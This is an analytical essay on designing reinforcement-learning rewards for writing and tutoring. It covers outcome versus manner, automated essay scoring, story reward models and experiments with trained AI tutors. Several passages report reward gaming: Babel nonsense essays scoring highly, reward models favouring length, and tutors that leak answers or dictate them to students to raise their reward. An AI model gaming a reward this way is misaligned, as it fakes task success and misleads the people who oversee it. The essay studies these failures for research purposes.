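Designers of a robot have to decide how much history to put into the state. Those who train language models normally include all of it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which x is the prompt and y the response:

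- The state is the prompt together with every token written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The new state is the old one with that token added at the end.
- The reward is 0 until the model writes the token that ends the response, and then it is R(x, y).

The state must include the history because the latest token alone is not enough to continue from. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with a phrase about a brown fox, where a state consisting only of "brown" would lack the words before it. *CPGD* (2025) describes another common formulation, in which the whole response is a single action and the reward is again a score for the prompt and response together.

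When a model generates text, the final state contains every token. A finished letter shows which memory the writer chose, what came before it and how the letter ended, whereas a clean kitchen does not show whether a robot scrubbed the pans with a fork. Any score for the text, including a score for tact, is therefore a function of the final state. Engineers can correctly call such a score an outcome reward even if everything it measures is manner, so the label does not show that the task has an outcome separate from its manner.

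The text does not record how long a reply took, unless someone adds the times. It also does not show whether the writer acted from a settled character, which Aristotle required for a just act, because that depends partly on what the writer would have done in other circumstances.

Scoring each letter separately also fails to reward variety. Suppose many people send a model the same request, and letters A and B would each score 8. A model that always sends A averages 8, and so does one that alternates between A and B. No score for single letters can make the second model better, even if the recipients would be dismayed to find that they had all received the same words. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do, including scores for whole trajectories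 and scores for whole policies. A score for the policy could reward variety directly. The trainer could also treat a hundred letters as one long transcript, which is the same restatement on a larger scale, but then a single number has to guide the writing of all hundred. The paper concludes that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

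### Separating an outcome from its value

To see what the restatement loses, it helps to split the scoring of a task into two steps. Let τ be the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, and let Q(τ) be its quality. Then write

Q(τ) = f(o(τ))

where o extracts an outcome from the transcript and f says how good that outcome is. The split works only if any two transcripts with the same outcome have the same quality, since f has no other information to go on.

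Every measure of quality can be split like this in two uninformative ways. First, o can return the entire transcript, and f is then simply Q. Consequentializers and the designers of history-based rewards rely on this restatement. Second, o can return the verdict "a good letter" or "a bad letter", which f turns into a number, but this moves the difficult judgement into o. A task has an independent outcome only if o discards differences between transcripts and people can compute o without using the standards by which they judge the performance.

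The table shows eight programs for sorting the list of four hundred surnames, some of them repeated, and eight letters of condolence. One imagined reader scored the letters from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

| | Sorting program | Is the list correct? | Letter of condolence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inserts each name into its place | Yes | Recalls the father teaching children to fish, then offers to cook on Friday | 8 |
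| 2 | Sorts two halves and merges them | Yes | Offers to cook on Friday, then recalls the fishing | 7 |
| 3 | Splits the names around a chosen name, repeatedly | Yes | Retells one of the father's jokes | 6 |
| 4 | Builds a heap and removes names in order | Yes | Recalls the fishing, then dwells on the writer's own losses | 3 |
| 5 | Swaps neighbouring names until none is out of order | Yes | Admits to having no words, and offers to visit | 5 |
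| 6 | Calls the language's built-in sorting function | Yes | Gives two lines of plain sympathy | 4 |
| 7 | Swaps neighbouring names, but stops after one pass | No | Explains that grief fades with time | 2 |
| 8 | Deletes repeated names, then sorts the rest | No | Points out that the father had a long life | 1 |

For the programs, o runs the code and returns whether the list is correct. This sorts the eight programs into two classes, so f needs only two entries, 1 for a correct list and 0 for an incorrect one, no matter how many more programs are added.

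For the letters, suppose o records whether a page with the father's name spelled correctly caught Thursday's post. All eight letters might pass, and f would then have to give them the same value, although the reader thinks they range from very good to very bad. Adding whether the letter recalls something particular about the father separates letters 1 to 4 from letters 5 to 8, but letters 1 and 4 are still in the same class, and one is much better than the other. Each further detail separates a few more letters, and because the reader gives all eight different scores, details have to be added to o until each letter is in its own class. At that point o only identifies the letter, and the whole judgement is in f, which lists the reader's score for each one.

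Letters 1 and 2 could share a class if the reader had scored them equally. But only someone who had read both and judged that the order made no difference would know they belonged together.

### What this changes for a reward

Someone who trains a model to sort can leave the choice of method to the model. Programs 1 to 6 all get a reward of 1, which is right if the client doesn't mind how long they take. A reward for letters has to depend on the choice and arrangement of words, because otherwise all eight letters would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. Whoever designs the reward has to decide whether a joke belongs in a letter of condolence, or accept whatever tendency the judge model has.

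Checking the scores is also different. If a judge model approves program 8, running the program on a list with two Kowalskis exposes the mistake, whatever anyone thinks of the code. If the judge model scores letter 7 above letter 1, the trainer can ask other readers, run the judge again, or present the letters in a different order. These checks are worth making because they can show that a score is unstable or that few people share it, but they compare one judgement with other judgements. If all the readers have the same bad taste, there is no separate fact about the letter that would expose the error, as the two Kowalskis do for the program.

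That does not make the scores arbitrary. Nearly everyone may agree that letter 8 is worse than letter 1 and have excellent reasons, but those reasons will be about how the letters are written.

If a model invents a ninth way of sorting, unlike any that programmers have used, f already has an entry for the result and the reward is 1, so training can discover a new method that reaches the same outcome. A ninth letter is a different outcome, and f has no entry for it until someone judges it. A judge model has to extrapolate from the letters it was trained on, and it is likely to be least reliable for the most original ones. If such a letter gets a very high score, the model that wrote it may have found a new way to console people or a quirk in the judge, and the score alone does not show which.

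Trainers who care about both result and manner often subtract a penalty from an outcome reward:

R = V − λP

V is the value of the outcome, P measures some fault of manner, and λ sets the trade-off between them. For a sorting program, V could be 1 for a correct list and P the running time. The formula makes sense there because a slow program can still be correct. For the letter, it is hard to say what V would be. If V is 1 whenever a letter exists, it is the same for all eight, and the penalty alone determines how they rank. If V measures how good the letter is, it already includes tact, and the penalty counts tactlessness twice. Some researchers use a reward of this form for tutoring, which assumes that a pupil's learning can be separated from the way the tutor taught.

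Even where result and manner are separate, a penalty may not express what the trainer wants. The trainer might want the highest average V that keeps average P below a fixed limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such a rule can violate an axiom of rational choice, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. With a limit on an average, mixing in a harmless third option can bring a forbidden option within the limit and so reverse the preference. In general, no single reward reproduces such a rule.

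### Independence comes in degrees

The two columns of the table are close to the extremes. Most readers of a condolence letter would not care whether it gave the date as "3 March" or "March 3", so o can discard something even for letters. Few people who commission a sorting program are completely indifferent to how it works. Tasks differ in how much of the quality an independently checkable outcome accounts for.

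One way to measure this is to ask how much of the variation in quality lies between outcome classes and how much remains within them:

share = variance of the class averages / total variance

Each class average is weighted by the number of transcripts in the class. If the quality of a sorting program is just whether its list is correct, the share is 1, since programs in the same class do not differ in quality. For the letters, let o be whether the letter recalls something particular about the father. Letters 1 to 4, which do, average 6, and letters 5 to 8 average 3. The overall average is 4.5, so the variance of the class averages is 1.5² = 2.25. The variance of all eight scores is 5.25, so the share is 2.25 / 5.25, or about 43 percent.

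This is a substantial share for such a simple check, but calculating it requires the reader's scores, so it measures how well an outcome can stand in for a judgement and does not replace the judgement. A high share also does not make an outcome independent, because the verdict "the reader liked it" could account for nearly all the variation.

The share also depends on which letters are in the sample, and training changes the sample. A model rewarded for including a memory of the father will soon include one in every letter, perhaps inventing one if the request did not supply it. All the letters are then in the same class, so the share falls to zero, although some are still much better than others.

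## Does a piece of writing have a result apart from the text?

Some kinds of writing have a practical purpose, and anyone can check whether they achieve it. A manual for a flat-pack bookcase, for example, is meant to help buyers build the bookcase. A sonnet has no such purpose, or none that people agree on. But for any kind of writing, we can propose an outcome outside the text, such as comprehension, changed belief, sales or readers' approval, and ask whether a text we would call bad could produce it. If one could, either the outcome is not what we meant by success or we were wrong to call the text bad.

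### Instructions, summaries and persuasion

To test a bookcase's assembly manual, a manufacturer could give fifty buyers the parts and the manual, give another fifty only the parts, and count the finished bookcases in each group. The second group is needed because if people can assemble the bookcase by guesswork, even a useless manual will seem to work. Suppose 45 buyers succeed with the manual and 20 without it. Most people would call it a good manual, even if it had ugly sentences and a misspelled heading. The way it is written matters mainly because it helps people build the bookcase, so the manual has an outcome independent of its text.

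A summary is harder to test. The obvious method is to have people read only the summary and then answer questions about the original. This catches omissions and mistakes, whatever anyone thinks of the prose. But whoever chooses the questions has to decide what was important in the original, just as a judge of the summary would. A list of forty unconnected facts might also let readers answer every question without understanding what the original was about. The result of a summary is therefore only partly independent of the text.

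Persuasive writing aims to change what people believe, and pollsters can measure this by comparing people who have read a leaflet with similar people who have not. A leaflet full of invented statistics might do very well on this measure. To a campaign manager, honesty is a rule about how to persuade, so the leaflet worked but broke a rule. A scientist writing up an experiment wants good evidence to convince readers, and nobody can check whether it did without assessing the argument. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that the speaker's task is to find the available means of persuasion, not to persuade. A speaker can search well and still lose the vote, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who cannot recover.

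### Poems, stories and personal letters

Collingwood would have called a manual craft and hoped that a sonnet would be art. The easiest outcome to count for poems and stories is sales, and a publisher may want nothing else. But a dull book can sell because of its cover, price or author's fame. Sales can also change when the text does not. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals, or seen their books disappear from shelves, after accusations of using AI.

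Sales and readers' ratings can also give different results. Holloway's column *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones, and an experiment in which readers rated AI stories higher. These findings are compatible, since self-published books differ in much besides their prose. But a model rewarded for sales could turn out differently from one rewarded for ratings.

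Readers' preferences are closer to what most writers want, but they are not clearly independent of the standards for judging the text. Readers have to judge two poems to vote between them, even if the pollster counting the votes does not. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that people without special knowledge of poetry rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets, including T. S. Eliot. They suggested that readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the others for incoherence. Someone who thinks Eliot the better poet will say that the ratings measured how easy the poems were to understand rather than how good they were.

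A longer-term outcome, such as whether people can still recite a poem after ten years, might be harder to reach by shortcuts, but people can also recite advertising jingles after forty. For a personal letter, the proposed result is usually something the recipient does or feels. For a letter of apology, that might be forgiveness, but a manipulative letter can win forgiveness, and an honest one can fail to because the injured person may have every right to stay angry.

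Good writing often produces each of these outcomes, but bad writing sometimes does too. That would matter less if some measurable feature correlated with quality closely enough to train on, and researchers have been looking for one since the 1960s.

### Grading essays by counting

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, described the first system for grading essays by computer, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. Page called the qualities that teachers care about, such as fluency and good diction, "trins", because they are intrinsic to good writing. The things that a computer could count were "proxes", or approximations. They included the length of the essay, the average length of its words and the number of commas. The system worked in four steps:

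1. Several teachers grade a set of essays.
2. A program counts the proxes in each essay.
3. A statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the teachers' average grade from the counts.
4. The program applies these weights to essays that the teachers have not graded.

If x₁ to xₖ are the counts and w₀ to wₖ are the weights, the grade is

grade = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

In an early trial with 276 school essays, the program agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Page printed a table of the agreement among five judges and challenged readers to say which one was the computer.

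Practised writers tend to use more commas and longer words. These don't themselves make an essay good, but counting them gives some information about its quality as long as pupils are simply trying to write well. The counts are much less informative once someone writes for a scoring program. Educational Testing Service, an American testing company, began using a program called e-rater alongside a human reader on a business-school admission test in 1999. When the company invited experts to trick the program, one got a top score by repeating the same few paragraphs dozens of times.

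Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this further in 2014 by building the Babel generator with a group of students. It turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. An essay on privacy opened with "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." A commercial scoring program gave it 5.4 out of 6. Researchers at Educational Testing Service later developed a filter to detect Babel essays, but it doesn't enable the scoring program to follow an argument.

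Defenders of machine scoring could reply that human graders take shortcuts too. In 2005, Perelman found that length alone predicted most of the grades human readers had given to sample essays for the SAT, the American college admission test. Defenders could also say that no pupil writes like Babel, but reinforcement learning resembles Babel's situation more than a pupil's, because it strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the text makes sense.

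### Making the real next chapter more predictable

A newer approach avoids grading prose and uses published novels as a kind of answer key. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, noted that correctness is ill-defined for stories and that collecting human judgements of long ones is expensive. But a published novel shows what one author actually wrote next. Their method trains a model to plan chapters:

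1. The researchers take a chapter of a novel and assemble information about the story. This consists of a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to come.
2. A language model, the planner, reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan for the chapter.
3. A frozen copy of the same model measures how well it can predict the author's real chapter, first without the plan and then with it.
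4. The planner receives a reward that depends on how much the plan helped.
5. The training program applies GRPO to several plans for the same chapter.

The measure in the third step is *perplexity*. If the real chapter has n tokens, and the model gives the i-th one probability pᵢ after reading those before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The improvement due to a plan is the percentage by which perplexity falls:

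improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100

Suppose the perplexity of the real chapter is 20 without a plan. Four different plans might then have the following results.

| Perplexity with the plan | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | −0.5% | 0 |
| 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 19.7 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| 19.5 | 2.5% | 1 |

Any improvement of 2 percent or more earns the full reward. Such small changes count because useful plans were rare at first. Before training, plans from the larger of the two models tested made the real chapter 0.06 percent harder to predict on average. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.60 percent for historical fiction to 1.68 percent for science fiction.

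The 30 novels were chosen from books published in 2024 or later to reduce the risk that the models had already seen them. Twenty-two supplied the 1,004 chapters used for training. To test the result, Gurung and Lapata had the frozen model write new chapters from the plans, and asked people who worked in creative writing to compare them. Their choices implied a 76.5 percent chance of preferring a chapter written from a trained plan to one written without a plan, and a 64.7 percent chance of preferring it to one written from an untrained plan. The advantage over having no plan was large for creativity (81.2 percent) and language (80.0 percent), but almost absent for plot (52.9 percent) and absent for characters (46.7 percent). Each comparison used only about twenty judgements, so these figures have a wide margin of error.

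The reward measures how much a plan helps one model predict the words one author chose. A program can compute this without anyone judging the prose, so in that sense the plan has an independent outcome. But the reward doesn't depend on the chapter the model then writes. Gurung and Lapata openly assume that plans which make the real chapter more likely will also lead to better new chapters. When they checked, they found a weak correlation of 0.33 between the improvement in prediction and readers' preferences across 60 comparisons.

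The reward can miss a good plan that departs from the original novel. The synopsis of one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, one of the novels used, says that Peter tells Carl that his son is missing, which he does by telephone in the book. A plan in which Peter walks to Carl's door and cannot get the words out might lead to a fine chapter, but it could receive no reward because it would probably do little to predict Moore's sentences. The reward would also work just as well with thirty terrible novels, and the planner would learn to anticipate those. The method therefore still depends on the literary judgement of the publishers and researchers who picked the books. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the model's.

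A follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), calls the method a "proxy reward objective" and includes a reward that also depends on a randomly chosen second chapter. In principle, this can lower the reward for a vague plan, such as "the chapter is interesting", that would suit nearly any chapter.

### How far readers agree

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key is an independent check on the tasters' judgments, which a reader who finds a story glib does not have.

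Hume took the joint verdict of practised and unprejudiced judges as the standard of taste. Critics have long objected that we recognise such judges partly by their liking for good books. But the proposal also implies that practised readers should agree with one another more than other people do, which researchers can test.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, ran such a test on short literary excerpts. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all graduates or students of master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 admired authors. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, imitated the same authors from the same instructions. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI versions without knowing which was which. Most of the writers judging a pair chose the human version in 82.7 percent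 of 150 pairs, while most of the lay readers did so in 44.0 percent.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The writers talked more about the narrator's voice and particular images. Two of them often picked out the same phrase as a strength or the same habit as a flaw.

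The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 to 0.67 among the writers and 0.07 to 0.22 among the lay readers. If chance alone produced agreement on half the pairs, two writers would have agreed on about 70 to 84 percent of pairs, and two lay readers on about 54 to 61 percent.

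Hume would have predicted this, but it has another possible explanation. The writers all lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35 years old, and had mostly trained in the same kind of programme. They may have agreed because training made them better at noticing what is good, or because it gave them the same tastes, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

The writers also stopped preferring human work when the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of individual authors. They preferred the AI version in 62.2 percent of 90 pairs, and the lay readers preferred it in 68.9 percent. In later interviews, some writers lost confidence in their own judgement, and one worried about having chosen whatever was easiest to read. Others decided that the point of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it. A reader who sees only the text cannot judge whether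 writing succeeds by that standard.

Agreement can be higher on other kinds of text. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write to instructions, 36 people with expertise in writing scored the models' texts, with two people scoring each text. Their kappa was 0.71, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Raters agree more easily when some texts are plainly worse than others, whereas Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked readers to choose between two careful imitations of the same author.

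*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work that often found low agreement on creative writing, and argues that disagreement is a lasting feature of such judgements and not simply noise. If so, averaging more readers' scores would make the result more stable but no more accurate.

### How well judge models match readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used a larger source of judgements, the votes on a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with clearly more votes as better. They kept a pair only if the winning story was posted later, so its lead could not come from having had longer to collect votes. They then asked judge models to pick the winners, and trained reward models on 43,827 other pairs. The table gives the main results.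 Guessing would score 50 percent.

| What made the choice | What it had to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best existing model tested | Votes on 2,480 pairs of human stories | 73% |
| The best reward models trained on votes | The same votes | 78% |
| A trained reward model that first explained its choice | The same votes | 72% |
| A trained reward model choosing between AI stories | Choices by 46 crowd-workers | 56.4% |

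In the last test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd-workers saw only the stories with the reward model's highest and lowest scores. Fein and colleagues treat the 56.4 percent agreement as confirmation that their model works on new stories, but it is only slightly better than chance, even though these pairs had the largest gaps in the model's scores. On three other collections of writing comparisons, consisting largely of AI drafts and edits, the model's accuracy was between 47 and 50 percent, although it reached 67 percent on a fourth. The model seems to have learned a good deal about what this forum's users vote for, but much less about writing in general.

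In the original pairs, the longer story had won the vote 65 percent of the time, and a reward model trained without correcting for this strongly favoured longer stories. Length was also one of the proxes that Page's program counted. The researchers removed enough pairs to balance the lengths, but this worked only because they knew to look for length. They acknowledge that votes also reflect humour, timing and the author's reputation.

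### The same words under another author's name

Readers' ratings of a text depend partly on who they think wrote it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested this in *Bot or not* (2026). In their first experiment, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers rated the AI stories higher, by 6 percent for quality and 8 percent for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). But they also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed a person had written.

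*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) kept the text the same and varied only the name above it. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude, with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no line. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. The name did change how much work readers imagined. They typically guessed that the human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent 6. People who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, although enjoying a story may make people assume that it took longer to write.

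The experiment was too small to detect a slight penalty for AI authorship, but larger experiments have found one. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, and University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that readers found AI-assisted writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the words were identical. Language models used as judges also penalize AI authorship, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025).

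If readers judge a short story differently when they know who wrote it, a trainer could treat that as a bias and remove it by hiding the author. Hiding the author is less reasonable for a letter of condolence, if part of the consolation is knowing that someone took the trouble to write it. A reward computed from the text alone is the same for two identical letters, even if a friend wrote one and a machine generated the other in seconds.

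### GPT-5.2 and the neglect of writing

At a public meeting in January 2026, a developer asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about complaints that the company's newest model, GPT-5.2, wrote prose that was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released eleven months earlier. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, that it had "limited bandwidth", and that it sometimes neglected one thing while working on another. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, also quotes a reviewer who found the new model's tone flatter.

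The story does not show that rewarding checkable answers damages prose. Altman did not say that, and a company short of staff and computing time could neglect writing whatever rewards it used. To show that the rewards were to blame, someone would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in how much they were trained with such rewards, then have readers compare their prose without knowing which copy wrote it.

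Altman promised that later models in the GPT-5 series would hopefully write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has released newer models since, but the experiments by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, Todasco and Cesare, and Fein and colleagues all used models older than GPT-5.2, so they can't show whether it kept the promise. The company can measure progress in coding by rerunning the same tests on each new model, but for prose it would need a panel of readers, and the result could depend on who was on it. When panels compared GPT-4o and its contemporaries with human writers, trained writers chose the humans five times out of six, while lay readers slightly preferred the models.

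## Is what the student learns the independent result of tutoring?

A teacher can find out whether a pupil has learned long division by setting ten sums and marking them, without having seen the lesson. The marking scheme contains no words describing the tutor, such as "patient" or "muddled". Tutoring is therefore the best counterexample to the claim that tasks of this kind have no independent outcome. A judge model can score a letter from its text alone, but someone has to test the pupil to find out what they learned, because the transcript of the lesson doesn't show it.

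*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,383 people and the GRE, an American admission test for postgraduate study. Participants took a test, spent an hour with a human tutor, with an AI tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The human tutors taught by video call and the AI tutors by typed chat, and none of the tutors had seen the second test. On average, people with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than people who watched the videos. They gained 0.6 points less than people with human tutors, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent, although they could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

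The researchers also scored how the tutors taught. They used six fixed rules to record things such as whether a tutor asked the student to explain something, and they asked expert tutors to compare the AI tutors' lesson plans. The experts tended to prefer plans by Anthropic's models. Among the strongest quarter of students on the quantitative test, however, four of the five largest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. That comparison was exploratory, but it shows that ranking tutors by how they teach can give a different order from ranking them by how much their students learn.

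### Rewarding a tutor for the student's answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used a student's success as a reward. One language model played the tutor. A weaker one, which stayed the same throughout training, played the student. They worked on mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, and training on each problem went as follows:

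1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about the problem, each of up to 16 turns.
2. After each conversation, the student tries the problem eight times with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is r_sol.
3. A judge model reads the conversation and gives four verdicts. Two concern whether the tutor gave too much away, and two concern style, such as whether the messages were short and the student did most of the talking. If all four are favourable, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
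4. The training program computes a reward for each conversation and uses GRPO to compare the eight.

Leaving aside some small bonuses and penalties for format, the reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

The first term comes from an answer key. The second subtracts a penalty, λ, for any conversation the judge rejects. The researchers trained a separate tutor at each of several values of λ and tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A different judge model counted the leaked solutions.

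| Training | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdict only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave the answer away three times as often after training as before. Larger penalties generally reduced both the leaks and the student's success. However, the tutor with λ = 1.25 did better on both counts than the one with λ = 1, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of the variation.

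The tutor in the last row was rewarded only for the judge's approval. It leaked answers the least, but raised the solve rate less than the untrained tutor did. This comparison favours the untrained tutor because its students could copy the answers it leaked.

One conversation shows how judging a tutor's manner can miss a failed lesson. In the problem, someone means to press a calculator's square key but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 asks short questions, lets the student do the arithmetic, and then congratulates the student on the answer 81. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print this as an example of good guidance, but checking the answer key is enough to find the error, without any theory of teaching.

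### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a tutor who tells the student the answer to a problem gets a solve rate of 0.9, and the judge rejects the conversation. A tutor who teaches gets a solve rate of 0.6 on the same problem, and the judge accepts the conversation. With a penalty of λ for rejection, their rewards are 0.9 − λ and 0.6, which are equal when λ = 0.3.

| Penalty λ | Reward for telling | Reward for teaching | What training encourages |
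|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Telling |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Telling |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Teaching |

The change at 0.3 is abrupt because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If the tutor tells in half of a group's conversations and teaches in the other half, a penalty of 0.29 pushes it towards telling as hard as no penalty would, and a penalty of 0.31 pushes it equally hard towards teaching.

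The penalty needed for teaching to earn more reward than leaking differs between problems. If teaching gets a solve rate of 0.85 on an easier problem, a penalty of just over 0.05 is enough, but if it gets only 0.2 on a harder one, the penalty has to exceed 0.7. Raising λ therefore makes teaching the better strategy on more problems, which may be why the leaks declined gradually. Once λ exceeds 1, an accepted conversation always earns more reward than a rejected one, even if the student gets every attempt wrong.

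The answer key can't determine λ, so someone has to choose it. The choice depends on why the trainer objects to the tutor telling students the answer. Many people object because they think students learn less when told. On that view, r_sol is a poor measure of learning, the penalty roughly corrects for it, and a better test could make the penalty unnecessary. Others may think a tutor should not hand over answers even if the student learns just as much. For them, λ represents how much success they would give up to have the tutor teach in the right manner.

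Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues lean towards the first view. They acknowledge that the true measure of learning is a later test of whether the student can apply what they learned to something new.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Two of the same researchers then changed the test but did not add a delay. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) pairs each problem with a variant that needs the same method but has a different answer. For example, one problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and its variant is to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. The tutor teaches the first problem, and the student's attempts at the second determine the reward.

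Before the student tries the second problem, the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)". The simulated student has no memory apart from the text in front of it, so after this *masking* all it has left from the tutoring is what it wrote itself. A tutor therefore gains from stating the method only if the student writes down something useful.

The program compares the student's success after the lesson with its success rate on the same variant without one. Each rate comes from 16 attempts. If the student has improved, the *normalised gain* is

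gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. A student who goes from 12 to 14 has the same gain, since both made half of the possible improvement. If the student gets worse, the program uses the simple difference between the two scores.

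The conversation also has to pass two gates, which a judge model decides by majority over three votes:

- *Correctness.* The tutor must not make a mathematical mistake or leave one of the student's mistakes standing. This gate also fails tutors who dictate sentences for the student to repeat.
- *No handover.* The tutor must not state the answer before the student does, name the key method before the student has made an attempt, or lay out the whole solution. Asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as naming the step.

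A conversation that fails either gate receives −0.2, regardless of the student's gain. If it passes both, it receives that gain, reduced if the tutor's messages or private reasoning were too long.

This removes the trade-off in choosing λ. If telling and teaching both produce a gain of 0.24, any penalty for telling makes teaching the better choice. Macina and colleagues could therefore use one setting for tutors with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. People still had to decide what counts as handing over a solution and that it should be penalized.

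### Equal gains from teaching and telling

Macina and colleagues trained the smallest tutor four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing, to find out what each part contributed. They then gave all four versions the same test, with a new problem and hidden tutor messages. A separate judge also rated the teaching from 1 to 5.

| Version of the training | Student's gain | Conversations with a handover | Rating of the teaching |
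|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| No masking | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |
| No new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |

The 13 percent figure is unreliable, because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student blank, and a blank message cannot reveal anything. The researchers also trained each version only once.

The gains are nearly identical, yet the tutor trained without gates gave away the solution about twice as often as the one trained with them. Macina and colleagues conclude that rewarding learning does not by itself separate teaching from telling. Masking stopped telling from working as a shortcut but did not penalize it, so nothing in training discouraged it.

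The same is true of larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave students the solution in 5 percent of conversations, and its students gained 0.21. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model gave it in 98 percent, and its students gained 0.19, although about a quarter of its conversations were cut short.

One explanation is that the tutor's way of teaching did not affect how much the student learned. If so, the gate against handover enforces a preference about manner. Another is that it did have an effect, but the test cannot detect it. A simulated student that copies a method into its own message can use it afterwards just as if it had worked the method out, whereas people can copy a method without understanding it, or understand it and then forget it. During development, the researchers also found tutors telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the tutor's words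 in the student's notes.

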